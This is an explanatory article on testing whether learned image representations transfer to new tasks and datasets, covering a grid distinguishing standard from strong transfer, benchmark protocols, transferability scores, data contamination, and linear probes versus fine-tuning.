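# Strong transfer and standard transfer: testing whether a learned representation generalises to new tasks and datasets

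## What strong transfer means

Transfer learning is the branch of machine learning that applies what a system learned on one task to another. A network that can already tell kinds of apple apart will usually learn to do the same for pears from fewer examples than a network that starts from random settings. Researchers have pursued the idea under various names since a 1995 workshop called "Learning to Learn", and it is now the usual way to build image and language systems. One group trains a large network once on plentiful data, and others adapt it to small tasks for which data are scarce.

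Standard transfer applies a representation to new classes but keeps the same kind of task. Going from apples to pears, for example, changes little, because the system still names a fruit in a photograph. Strong transfer changes both the kind of task and the source of the data, as in going from naming fruit in photographs to judging the distance to the next vehicle in footage from a moving car.

### What a network carries over

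A task is a question about an input with a fixed range of permitted answers, such as which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows. A dataset is a collection of inputs gathered in a particular way, usually labelled with the right answers. ImageNet, the starting point for much work on visual transfer, has about 1.28 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds.

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network used in many transfer experiments, the last list before the answer has 2,048 numbers. That list is the network's representation of the image, and the layers that compute it are the encoder. A small final rule, the readout, turns the representation into an answer. For ImageNet, the readout computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers for each of 1,000 kinds of object, adds a constant to each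 sum, and picks the kind with the largest result. In symbols, the encoder turns an image x into r(x), and the readout computes W·r(x) + b, where W is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns and b is a list of the 1,000 constants.

To transfer the network, an engineer discards W and b, keeps the encoder, and fits a new readout to the target task. If the task is to classify 200 species of bird, the readout's new weight table has 200 rows. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) call the encoder the feature generator and the readout the task-specific head, and other writers use other terms. The encoder can stay frozen while the new readout trains, or it can continue training along with the readout, which is called fine-tuning.

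It is not obvious that a representation should transfer to a task that played no part in its training. The usual explanation is that the inputs have structure that doesn't depend on the task. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent hypothesise that a good representation captures the underlying factors that produce the data, and that different tasks depend on overlapping subsets of those factors. A photograph of a car, for example, reflects the car's shape and colour, the light, the angle and the distance from the camera. Naming the car and telling it from a van both depend mostly on shape, so an encoder that has learned to do one has already learned most of what it needs for the other.

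The same argument gives a reason for doubt. Training on object names does not reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help with naming, and a car has the same name at five metres and at fifty. If anything, the network should give the same answer at both distances. Only an experiment can show whether the 2,048 numbers still encode distance.

### Two questions and a grid

These experiments differ in whether the dataset is new and whether the task type is new. A dataset is new if someone collected or generated it in a different way from the training data. A task type is new if it requires using the input to answer a different kind of question.

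| | Same task type | New task type |
|---|---|---|
| **Same dataset** | Ordinary generalisation (same classes) or standard transfer (new classes) | Cross-task transfer |
| **New dataset** | Cross-dataset transfer | Strong transfer |

Take an encoder that has learned to name ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, and test it on four things.

Classifying new photographs of the same 1,000 kinds requires only ordinary generalisation, because the old readout still applies and nothing new has to be fitted. Even this is harder than it sounds. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, tested twelve well-known networks on 10,000 new images that another team had collected following ImageNet's conventions. All twelve did worse than on the official validation photographs, by 11.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

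Testing an encoder on photographs of bird species it was not trained on is an example of standard transfer. The old readout has no rows for these species, so the test requires fitting a new one, but the task is still to identify what an ordinary photograph shows.

Classifying sketches of the original 1,000 classes tests cross-dataset transfer. The labels stay the same, but the sketches lack colour and most texture, so an encoder that relied on fur to recognise dogs is likely to do poorly.

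A network needs strong transfer to judge how far away the nearest vehicle is in frames taken from a moving car. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver et al., 2019) includes this test, using frames from the driving dataset KITTI. The network has to place the vehicle in one of four distance ranges.

None of the four falls in the top right cell. One could fill it by reusing the ImageNet photographs for a new task, such as counting the objects in each one or locating the main object.

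Whether a dataset counts as new is a matter of degree. A tester can hold some bird species out of ImageNet and test on those, which keeps the dataset the same, or use birds from a separate collection, which adds some cross-dataset transfer to the standard kind. The addition is small if both collections consist of ordinary photographs, but it would be larger if one consisted of satellite images.

In the grid, the task type is the question, whatever form the answer takes. Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share*, call two tasks homogeneous if their objectives are similar and heterogeneous if they differ, which is close to the grid's second question. But they also sort tasks by the form of the labels, so a task with categories as labels is classification and one with continuous values is regression. Zhai and colleagues turned every task in their benchmark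 into classification so that one piece of software could run them all, and therefore gave the distance to the car in four ranges instead of metres. Sorting by labels would make judging distance the same type of task as naming dogs, although the two tasks ask clearly different questions.

### Why the formal definition does not separate birds from distances

Later surveys build on a definition from *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2009), which uses two concepts, the domain and the task. A domain D is a pair {X, P(X)}, where the feature space X contains every possible input and the probability distribution P(X) gives how often each input occurs. A task T is a pair {Y, f}, where the label space Y contains the permitted answers and the function f assigns an answer to each input. In probabilistic terms, f(x) is P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

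Now take a source domain D_S with its task T_S, and a target domain D_T with its task T_T. Transfer learning is the attempt to learn the target function f_T better by drawing on D_S and T_S, on the condition that

D_S ≠ D_T or T_S ≠ T_T.

The definition counts a case as transfer if either the domain or the task differs. With the new photographs of the old kinds, neither differs, so Pan and Yang class the case as traditional machine learning. With the sketches, the labels are the same but P(X) is very different, so only the domain differs. With the frames from the car, Y is now a set of four distance ranges and P(X) is a distribution over road scenes, so both the domain and the task differ.

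The birds are the awkward case. The task differs because Y has changed from 1,000 kinds of object to 200 species. The domain also differs, because a set of pictures containing only birds has a different P(X) from a set that includes teapots and lorries. Formally, the birds are therefore in the same position as the car.

| Test | Domain differs | Task differs | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
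| New photos of the 1,000 kinds | no | no | Ordinary generalisation |
| Sketches of the 1,000 kinds | yes | no | Cross-dataset transfer |
| Unseen bird species | yes | yes | Standard transfer |
| Distance in driving frames | yes | yes | Strong transfer |

The finer categories in the same survey do not separate these cases either. Pan and Yang call transfer inductive whenever the target task differs from the source task, whether or not the domains match, so the term covers both the bird task and the distance task. Their definition treats Y only as a set. {sparrow, finch, heron} and {near, middling, far} are both sets of three labels, and nothing in the definition distinguishes names from distances.

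Later definitions are just as broad. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) extends the definition to several source domains. Jiang and colleagues require either a shift in the data distribution or a discrepancy between the tasks, which is the same "or". *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that the field still lacks a standard technical definition, and offers one in which the source and target domains may be the same. This breadth suits surveys, which catalogue methods, and engineers, who fine-tune a network in much the same way for birds as for distances. But the definition wasn't designed to grade how far a representation transfers, so a claim that a network "transfers" doesn't specify which row of the table it refers to.

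### An unsettled label

"Strong transfer" has no agreed definition in the literature, and the words are also used in other senses. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes a hope for "much stronger transfer to new tasks", using "stronger" as a comparison rather than to name a category. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* that "weak" and "strong" learnability are no longer equivalent when test data do not follow the distribution of the training data. There, "strong" describes how small an error a learner can reach given enough data, not the distance between two tasks. In *Allspark* (2026), "weak to strong transfer" means passing guidance from a weaker model to a stronger one.

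The established terms cover parts of the grid, with some overlap. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines domain adaptation as the case where the input and label spaces stay the same and only the probabilities change, as in the sketch test. Domain generalisation is similar, but usually also requires that the learner gets no data from the new domain beforehand. Rohlfs illustrates it with a benchmark in which a network must recognise the same objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

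"Cross-task" is the ambiguous term, so a reader who sees it in a paper's title has to check what the tasks were. Rohlfs, who remarks on the lack of a "universally accepted lexicon", uses task generalisation to cover both an image classifier that learns a new set of objects and a text summariser that learns to answer questions. The grid would separate these. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) goes further and uses "cross-task transfer" for a setting where only the classes are new. A typical experiment in that field trains on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and tests on 5 to 9 from the same dataset. In the grid, this is a fairly easy case of standard transfer.

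Psychologists use the older terms near transfer and far transfer for carrying a skill to a similar or dissimilar situation, though *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that laboratory attempts to demonstrate either have had limited success. Strong transfer resembles far transfer, but the grid is more specific because it distinguishes a change in the data from a change in the question.

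Experimenters often measure transfer to new tasks and robustness to new data separately. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020), for example, tests its networks for transfer on Zhai and colleagues' 19-task benchmark and for robustness on eight datasets that shift the data in various ways. Good scores on both do not establish strong transfer. A network could handle new tasks on familiar data and familiar tasks on new data but still fail when both change, and only a test that changes both can rule that out.

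### What rides on the difference

Success at standard transfer is weaker evidence of general understanding than people often assume. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a trained network must have learned general and reliable concepts because parts of it serve for related tasks. This reuse does show that the features are more than accidents of one training set. But if the related tasks all consist of naming things, it shows only that the network is good at naming things. A person who has learned a concept from one example can use it for much besides recognition, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) point out in *The Omniglot challenge*.

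Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on 1,000 labelled examples of each new task and compared them with the same network trained from scratch on those examples alone. ImageNet training raised accuracy from 48.0% to 90.4% on naming 37 breeds of cat and dog, but only from 63.8% to 73.9% on estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle in the driving frames. On estimating the distance to the nearest object in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the ImageNet-trained network scored 58.3%, slightly below the 59.2% of the network trained from scratch.

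## Choosing the target tasks and keeping them unseen

Those results depended heavily on the choice of target. ImageNet training would have looked very helpful for new tasks if Zhai and colleagues had tested only cats and dogs, and useless if they had tested only the computer-generated scenes. So a tester claiming strong transfer has to justify the choice of targets before anyone can interpret the scores.

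A study needs at least one target in the strong-transfer cell of the grid, and testing the neighbouring cells too helps show whether a failure comes from the new data or the new task. Suppose an ImageNet encoder fails to judge distance in driving frames. If it can judge distance in ordinary photographs, the new data probably caused the failure. If it can't, but can name the vehicles in the driving frames, the new task is the more likely cause.

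### What a poor target lets through

Some target tasks are so easy that even an untrained encoder does well on them. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*. They fitted readouts to five labelled images from each of five classes, then tested them on new images from the same classes, where guessing would score 20%. With a frozen encoder trained on everyday photographs, the readouts reached 87.48% on diseased crop leaves and 75.69% on satellite images. With random weights in the same network, they still reached 69.68% and 58.00%. Much of that accuracy probably comes from colour and coarse texture, which even random filters preserve. Reporting only the 87.48% would therefore give the training too much credit.

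A target can also be too hard. On chest X-rays, the same readouts scored 21.80% with the random encoder and 25.35% with the trained one, and fine-tuning the whole network raised that only to 25.97%. Every method scored only a few points above guessing, so this target is of little use for ranking them.

Held-out classes can lie so close to the trained ones that they test very little. One way to look for this, from *On Transfer in Classification* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2024), is to fit a flat boundary between two classes in the representation and count how many other pairs of classes it also separates. In the paper's example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the boundary between cats and trucks also separated cars from dogs. At best, four such boundaries can distinguish sixteen classes. An encoder trained on a good spread of classes may therefore need no new boundaries for the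 held-out ones.

### The protocols in common use

Most published tests of transfer in image recognition follow one of a few fixed protocols, none of which was designed to test strong transfer.

| Protocol | What is new in the test | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot episodes on held-out classes | Classes | Standard transfer |
| Base-to-new test of prompts | Classes | Standard transfer |
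| Domain-generalisation test of prompts | Source or style of the images | Cross-dataset transfer |
| Cross-dataset test of prompts | Classes and dataset | Cross-dataset transfer, mostly |
| Few-shot episodes on remote image types | Classes, dataset and often the camera | Cross-dataset transfer, arguably more |

In a few-shot episode, or N-way K-shot task, the tester draws N classes at random from a held-out pool and supplies K labelled images of each, called the support set. The score is the accuracy on further images of those classes, the query set. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used five classes, one or five support images per class and 16 query images, and averaged over 600 episodes. Its two sources were mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes split into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, and CUB, which has 11,788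 photographs of 200 bird species, split 100, 50 and 50 in the same order.

The three prompt tests apply to models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a heron" for each candidate class. Prompt tuning keeps the model frozen and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from a small number of labelled images. *CoAPT* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which uses 11 datasets and 16 labelled images per class.

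In the base-to-new test, the tester splits each dataset's classes into two groups, tunes on the base group and tests on both. The summary score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2bn/(b + n), which is low if either is low. In the cross-dataset test, the tester tunes on ImageNet and tests on the other ten datasets, which cover pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, actions, satellite images and general objects. Recognising an action or a texture is arguably a new task, so a couple of these targets are closer to strong transfer, but papers usually report the average over all ten. The domain-generalisation test keeps ImageNet's classes but uses different images, such as sketches.

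Guo and colleagues built the few-shot test on image types far from ordinary photographs. They graded four targets by how many of three properties of such photographs they keep: perspective, natural scenes and colour. Crop leaves keep all three, satellite images lose perspective, close-ups of skin lesions also lose the natural scene, and chest X-rays lose all three. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) points out that none of the four involves objects. The readout still has to decide which kind of thing a picture shows, though diagnosing a lung disease is arguably a different question from naming an animal. Counting or judging distance would therefore be a much clearer case of strong transfer.

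### Rankings that change with the dataset

In 2019 the leading few-shot methods used meta-learning, in which a network is trained on thousands of small tasks made from the training classes. Chen and colleagues compared four such methods with a baseline that trains a classifier in the ordinary way, freezes the encoder, and fits a new linear readout to the support set. They also tested a variant, Baseline++, whose readout compares directions instead of taking a weighted sum. The table gives their five-way, five-shot accuracies with an 18-layer network.

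| Method | Birds to unseen birds | Objects to unseen objects | Objects to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.85% | 74.27% | 65.57% |
| Baseline++ | 83.58% | 75.68% | 62.04% |
| MatchingNet | 84.45% | 68.88% | 53.07% |
| ProtoNet | 86.64% | 73.68% | 62.02% |
| MAML | 83.47% | 65.72% | 51.34% |
| RelationNet | 84.05% | 69.83% | 57.71% |

When both training and test classes were birds, the baseline came last, though four of the other five methods beat it by less than two points. When training used everyday objects and the test used birds, it came first, 14 points ahead of MAML. Chen and colleagues argue that the meta-learners adapt too little when the new classes are very different because they were trained only on tasks from one dataset, whereas the baseline fits a new readout for each task. They tested this by giving MatchingNet and MAML extra adaptation steps, and both improved markedly,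 most of all when tested on birds after training on objects.

The baseline doesn't always do best when the dataset changes. Chen and colleagues also trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets and tested on English letters and digits from another collection. With one example per class, the four meta-learners scored between 70.43% and 75.55%, while the baseline scored 63.94%. With five examples, the gap nearly closed. Chen and colleagues attributed the baseline's weakness to training without image augmentation.

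Guo and colleagues found a larger reversal on their four remote targets. Averaged over all targets and support-set sizes, fine-tuning the whole network scored 67.23%, against 59.78% for ProtoNet, the best of the meta-learners. MatchingNet averaged 50.21%, below the 53.99% of a network with random weights. MetaOpt, then the state of the art, scored below the older ProtoNet, and an add-on designed for changes of domain lowered accuracy. On average, the meta-learning methods scored 12.8 points below simple fine-tuning.

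Later results were more mixed. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that adding meta-learning to fine-tuning helped slightly on targets near the training data, while simple fine-tuning did better on distant ones. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) reports that meta-learning with an extra module beat fine-tuning on natural images of birds, cars, places and plants. *Meta-Album* (2023) found that cross-domain accuracy was lower than within-domain accuracy, but not dramatically.

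By 2025 much of the competition had moved to prompt-tuned CLIP, and the ranking of methods still depended on the test. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tabulates results for sixteen tuning methods and untuned CLIP. On the base-to-new test, all sixteen beat untuned CLIP's harmonic mean of 71.70%, and the best reached 80.66%. On the cross-dataset test, the best reached only 67.00%, against 65.12% for untuned CLIP, and two methods, CoOp and ProGrad, scored below untuned CLIP. The top method on the first test came third on the second, but ProMetaR fell from second to thirteenth. CoOp did beat untuned CLIP on the domain-generalisation test, 59.28% to 57.18%, so whether tuning helps can depend on the test used, even when both tests change the data.

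The averages don't show how poorly many of the tuned methods did on the hardest targets. Eleven of the sixteen did worse than plain CLIP on satellite images, and fourteen did worse at telling aircraft models apart.

### Estimating the distance beforehand

It would be convenient to know how far a target lies from the source task before training anything on it. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, propose a measure that needs only the labels. Take a set of images in which each one has a source label z and a target label y. The conditional entropy of the target labels given the source labels is

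H(Y|Z) = − Σ P(y,z) · log [ P(y,z) / P(z) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and the probabilities are simply frequencies in the data. It measures how uncertain the target label remains once the source label is known.

Suppose the source task is to tell cars from dogs in eight photographs, four of each, and one target task is to say whether the scene is outdoors. All four cars and two of the dogs are outdoors. The cars contribute nothing to the conditional entropy of the target label y given the source label z, because for them P(y,z)/P(z) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. "Dog, outdoors" has P(y,z) = 2/8 and P(z) = 4/8, so the ratio is 1/2, its base-2 logarithm is −1, and the contribution is 1/4. "Dog, indoors" also contributes 1/4, so the total is half a bit. If the target task is instead to say whether the object is near or far, with two cars and two dogs at each distance, all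 four pairs of labels contribute 1/4. The total is then one bit, the highest value possible with two equally common target labels.

Tran and colleagues proved that the average log-probability a transferred model gives to the right target labels is at least the source model's average log-probability on the right source labels, minus H(Y|Z). The proof builds a crude classifier that takes the network's guess at the source label and looks up how often each target label goes with it. A trained readout does at least as well, provided the family of readouts includes this rule. If a network tells cars from dogs perfectly, the bound guarantees a typical probability of at least 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71, on the right answer in the outdoor task. In the near/far task it guarantees only 0.5, which is chance level.

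A representation may still transfer well when the guarantee is low, because the calculation leaves out the representation itself. It may encode distance, for example, even though the labels "car" and "dog" don't. This matters most for strong transfer, where the old labels usually carry little information about the new ones. A tester can therefore choose targets with high conditional entropy, because success on them must come from information in the representation beyond the source labels.

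The measure also requires both sets of labels on the same images, so it applies only to the top row of the grid. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction in *LEEP*. Their method first runs the trained network, with its old readout, on the target images. An ImageNet network spreads its probability over ImageNet's classes even for a satellite image of a river. None of those classes fits, but that doesn't matter because they serve only as dummy labels. The method then tabulates how often each target label goes with each dummy label, uses the table as a classifier, and averages the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct target label. Scores closer to zero suggest easier transfer. More classes tend to lower the score, so comparing targets with different numbers of classes can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues found that the score tracked accuracy well on 200 tasks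 for each of two source networks, but every task was to name things in small photographs, using between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100.

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, cover a change in both labels and data. They start from a reference task, such as ImageNet, on which the tester can measure the network's loss, and bound the target loss by the sum of three terms:

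- the reference loss, reweighted towards the classes that matter for the target;
- the conditional entropy between the two label sets;
- the distance between the two clouds of representations, after a linear transformation has brought them as close as it can.

Here too, a small sum guarantees a good result, but a large sum does not rule one out. Because there is no sensible way to map kinds of object to ranges of distance, the bound will probably be loose for most cases of strong transfer.

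Researchers have mostly tested such scores on a related use, choosing the best of several pretrained networks for one target, and the scores have performed poorly. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, compared six scores with a fixed list that ranked networks roughly by size, whatever the target. They measured agreement with the true ranking by weighted Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and gives the top places the most weight. The fixed list averaged 0.91, and the best of the six scores, LogME, averaged 0.57.

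The choice of target also changes which score looks best. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) found that the GBC score consistently beat H-score on one dataset of scenes and consistently lost to it on a second. On surgical video, *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a tau of about 0.83 for LogME, while another score, TransRate, ranked the networks backwards. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), Claßen, Sourget and colleagues applied seven scores to random subsets of eight medical datasets. Small changes in the subset altered the rankings, and overall agreement with the fine-tuned results was low. For now, these scores can suggest which targets to try, but they can't replace running the experiment.

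### What "unseen" requires

Zhai and colleagues forbid pretraining on any of their benchmark's evaluation images. The ban has to include using them without labels, because many encoders now learn that way. An encoder can also train on test images by accident. The distributors of CUB warn that some of its bird photographs also appear in ImageNet, so an encoder pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on a few of CUB's test images.

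Some methods use target images openly. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* includes a baseline that trains its encoder on unlabelled images from the target domain. Guo and colleagues tested transductive fine-tuning, which adjusts the network with statistics from the query images, and it raised average accuracy from 67.23% to 68.14%. Both methods are legitimate when the images are available in advance, but the results show adaptation to a known target, which is a weaker claim than transfer to an unseen one.

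Labels from the target task can leak into the evaluation through the choice of settings. Many methods for adapting CLIP to a few examples choose their learning rates and mixing weights on a labelled validation set from each target, according to *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024). Accuracy drops with only a few validation images, and further with none. Guo and colleagues left open how to choose settings without target data, but suggested using validation data from the source domain.

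In a base-to-new test of CLIP, the new classes are new to the learned prompt, but CLIP's training data very likely included captioned pictures of cats, roses and aeroplanes. The test measures whether tuning the prompt on some classes harms CLIP's performance on others. It does not show that CLIP can recognise classes it has never seen.

Training sets of this size have to be searched for overlap by computer. Comparing file fingerprints catches exact copies but misses images that have been cropped, resized or compressed. To find these, a program turns every image into a short list of numbers, finds the closest training images for each test image, and flags pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. An ordinary image encoder is poorly suited to making these lists, because it also gives similar numbers to two different photographs of the same bird. A person therefore has to inspect some of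 the matches and set the threshold for each dataset.

The next step is to measure how much the copies matter by comparing accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the images that have no match. In the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers did this for 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Duplicates explain very little of CLIP's performance on those tests. But outsiders can't repeat the check because OpenAI has not released the training images. A search for copies also doesn't show whether the training set contained thousands of different pictures of the same classes.

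### How a fixed suite wears out

Choosing between methods by their test scores can make the best one look more accurate than it is, even if no network trains on the test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 images, and a researcher tries twenty variants of a method that all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the variants' errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 82.4% on average, and the apparent gain would be due entirely to chance. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but researchers across a field try far more than twenty variants.

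The networks that Rohlfs tested all scored lower on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs, and by similar amounts. Slightly harder new photographs would explain this better than over-tuning to the old ones, which should have hurt some networks much more than others.

A suite also becomes less useful when its scores bunch together. With 50 labelled images per class, every pretrained network in Guo and colleagues' transfer-learning comparison scored between 96% and 98% on the crop leaves, too close together to distinguish the networks. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still tests on the same four datasets. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in the standard suite for transferability scores, where ResNet-152 ranked first on eight of ten datasets. When they removed the larger versions of the same designs, agreement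 with the true ranking fell below 0.6 for every transferability score on all but two of the datasets they examined. They recommend comparing networks of similar size, with at most one from each family.

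## Reading out what the representation holds

After choosing a target task and keeping it out of training, the tester fits a new readout to labelled examples of it. The score depends on both the encoder and the readout, because a weak readout can miss information that the representation holds, and a powerful one can learn the task with little help from the representation.

### Nearest neighbours and linear probes

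The simplest method, k-nearest neighbours, requires no further training. The tester runs the labelled target images through the frozen encoder and stores their representations. Each test image then gets the most common label among the k stored representations most similar to its own. A good score shows that the encoder already places images with the same label close together.

A bad score shows much less, because similarity depends on all the numbers. Suppose one of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers tracks the distance to the nearest vehicle, while the others track the type of vehicle, the weather and the road. The neighbours of a frame with a distant lorry will then be other frames with lorries, at any distance. Numbers on a larger scale also affect similarity more. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that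 putting all the numbers on the same scale made no significant difference to some encoders and greatly helped others.

A linear probe can pick out the one useful number. It keeps the encoder frozen and learns the weights W and constants b in W·r(x) + b from the labelled target images. Because the probe can only compute weighted sums of the representation's values and add constants, a good score is fairly direct evidence of what the representation holds. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a video-language model. A probe predicted whether the model had enough evidence to answer a question, and the paper concludes from its success that the network had already computed this information.

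That doesn't mean training put the information there, since Guo and colleagues' readouts did well on crop leaves even with an untrained network.

A bad probe score doesn't show that the information is absent, either. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, with the vehicle near if both have the same sign and far otherwise. The near cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the far cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant c, so its outputs for the two near cases add up to 2c, and so do its outputs for the two far cases. No threshold can therefore separate the near cases from the far ones. Multiplying the two numbers would separate them, but a linear probe can't do that.

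*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports results for linear probes fitted at each depth of a frozen encoder to detect abnormal kidneys. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.605, while fine-tuning the whole encoder reached 0.840. (AUC is the probability that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The study attributes the difference to useful signal that a linear classifier can't recover from frozen features. But fine-tuning may also have learned new features from the kidney labels, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The probes also used an average over the whole scan, which may have obscured small lesions.

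### More powerful readouts

Many newer image encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each. They often add one more list, the CLS token, for the image as a whole. A linear probe normally uses either the CLS token or the average of the patch lists. Neither is ideal for judging the distance to a vehicle that covers three of the 196 patches.

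An attention readout learns which patches to use. In its simplest form, it learns a list of numbers q and gives patch i, with representation pᵢ, the weight

aᵢ = exp(q·pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·pⱼ).

An attention readout applies a linear rule to the weighted average Σ aᵢpᵢ. A larger version adds a small non-linear network, which could also handle the two-sign problem. With the encoder frozen, *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports results from linear probes on the patch average and the CLS token, a minimal attention readout, and a non-linear attention readout.

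The more a readout can compute, the less we can infer about the encoder from its success. A readout with unlimited capacity and unlimited labels does at least as well on raw pixels as on any representation, because an encoder can't add information to its input. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare this with an intercepted coded message that contains the enemy's plan but doesn't help someone who can't break the code. They also cite two studies of language models in which researchers had to limit the readout's size or its training data before pretrained encoders scored better than random ones.

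Some researchers now use a language model as the readout. They train a small connector that turns the encoder's patch features into inputs for the language model, which then answers questions about the image. One readout can then cover counting, distance and naming, but it has hundreds of millions or billions of parameters and has already learned a great deal from text.

### What fine-tuning tests

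Full fine-tuning changes the encoder along with the readout, so the final encoder no longer computes the representation under test. If the fine-tuned network scores better than the same network trained from scratch, this shows that the original encoder was a good starting point for learning the task.

*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters when comparing encoders. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in five ways. One was ordinary training to predict the label, and the other four used contrastive training, alone or combined with another objective. Contrastive training makes the representations of matching images similar and those of other images different. Matching images could be two altered copies of one photograph or two photographs with the same label. Islam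 and colleagues then tested all five encoders on twelve datasets, including satellite images, skin lesions, handwritten characters and textures.

With a linear readout on frozen encoders, the ordinarily trained encoder came last, and the best contrastive encoder beat it by 5.63 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning on the full target datasets, the ordinary encoder scored 88.13% and the contrastive one 88.56%, a gap of 0.43 points. With only 1,000 labelled images per target, the gap was 1.48 points. The contrastive encoder's representation was clearly better for these targets, but fine-tuning with enough labels removed nearly all of the difference.

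Researchers have disagreed about whether linear probes predict fine-tuned results. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) found an overall linear correlation between the two among ResNets of different depths and widths. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) recounts that the developers of masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, argued that the two scores are uncorrelated and that linear probes miss strong non-linear features. Both could be right if the correlation holds within one family of networks but not between families. Marks and colleagues found that differences between linear-probe and fine-tuned scores came more from the network's architecture than from the kind of pretraining.

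### How fine-tuning can damage features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can make a good encoder worse on images unlike the labelled ones it was tuned on.

Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder computes r = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and is already perfect, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The readout multiplies r by a number v, which starts at 0. In the labelled target data, x₂ happens to be 0 in every example.

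A linear probe changes only v, which reaches 1, and the model then gives the right answer for every input, including those where x₂ isn't 0. Fine-tuning can change v, b₁ and b₂ together. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout the labelled data, so b₂ stays at 1. Both v and b₁ grow until v·b₁ = 1, and with very small training steps they end near v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the labelled data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. This happens because v starts at a bad value. If v starts at 1, the training error is zero from the beginning and fine-tuning changes nothing.

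Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random readout has some error on shifted data at every point in training, so early stopping does not remove it. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on data like the training data, because it can correct the features.

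They then tested real networks on ten shifts. In one, the network learned to classify sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. The table gives average accuracies on test images from the same source as the labelled images and on test images from the shifted source.

| Method | Same source | Shifted source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
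| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On the sketch task, fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the shifted images and the linear probe scored 79.7%. The probe outperformed fine-tuning on every shift but two of the ten, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original datasets closely. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images helped fine-tuning only a little, and it still scored below the probe (61.3% against 67.1%).

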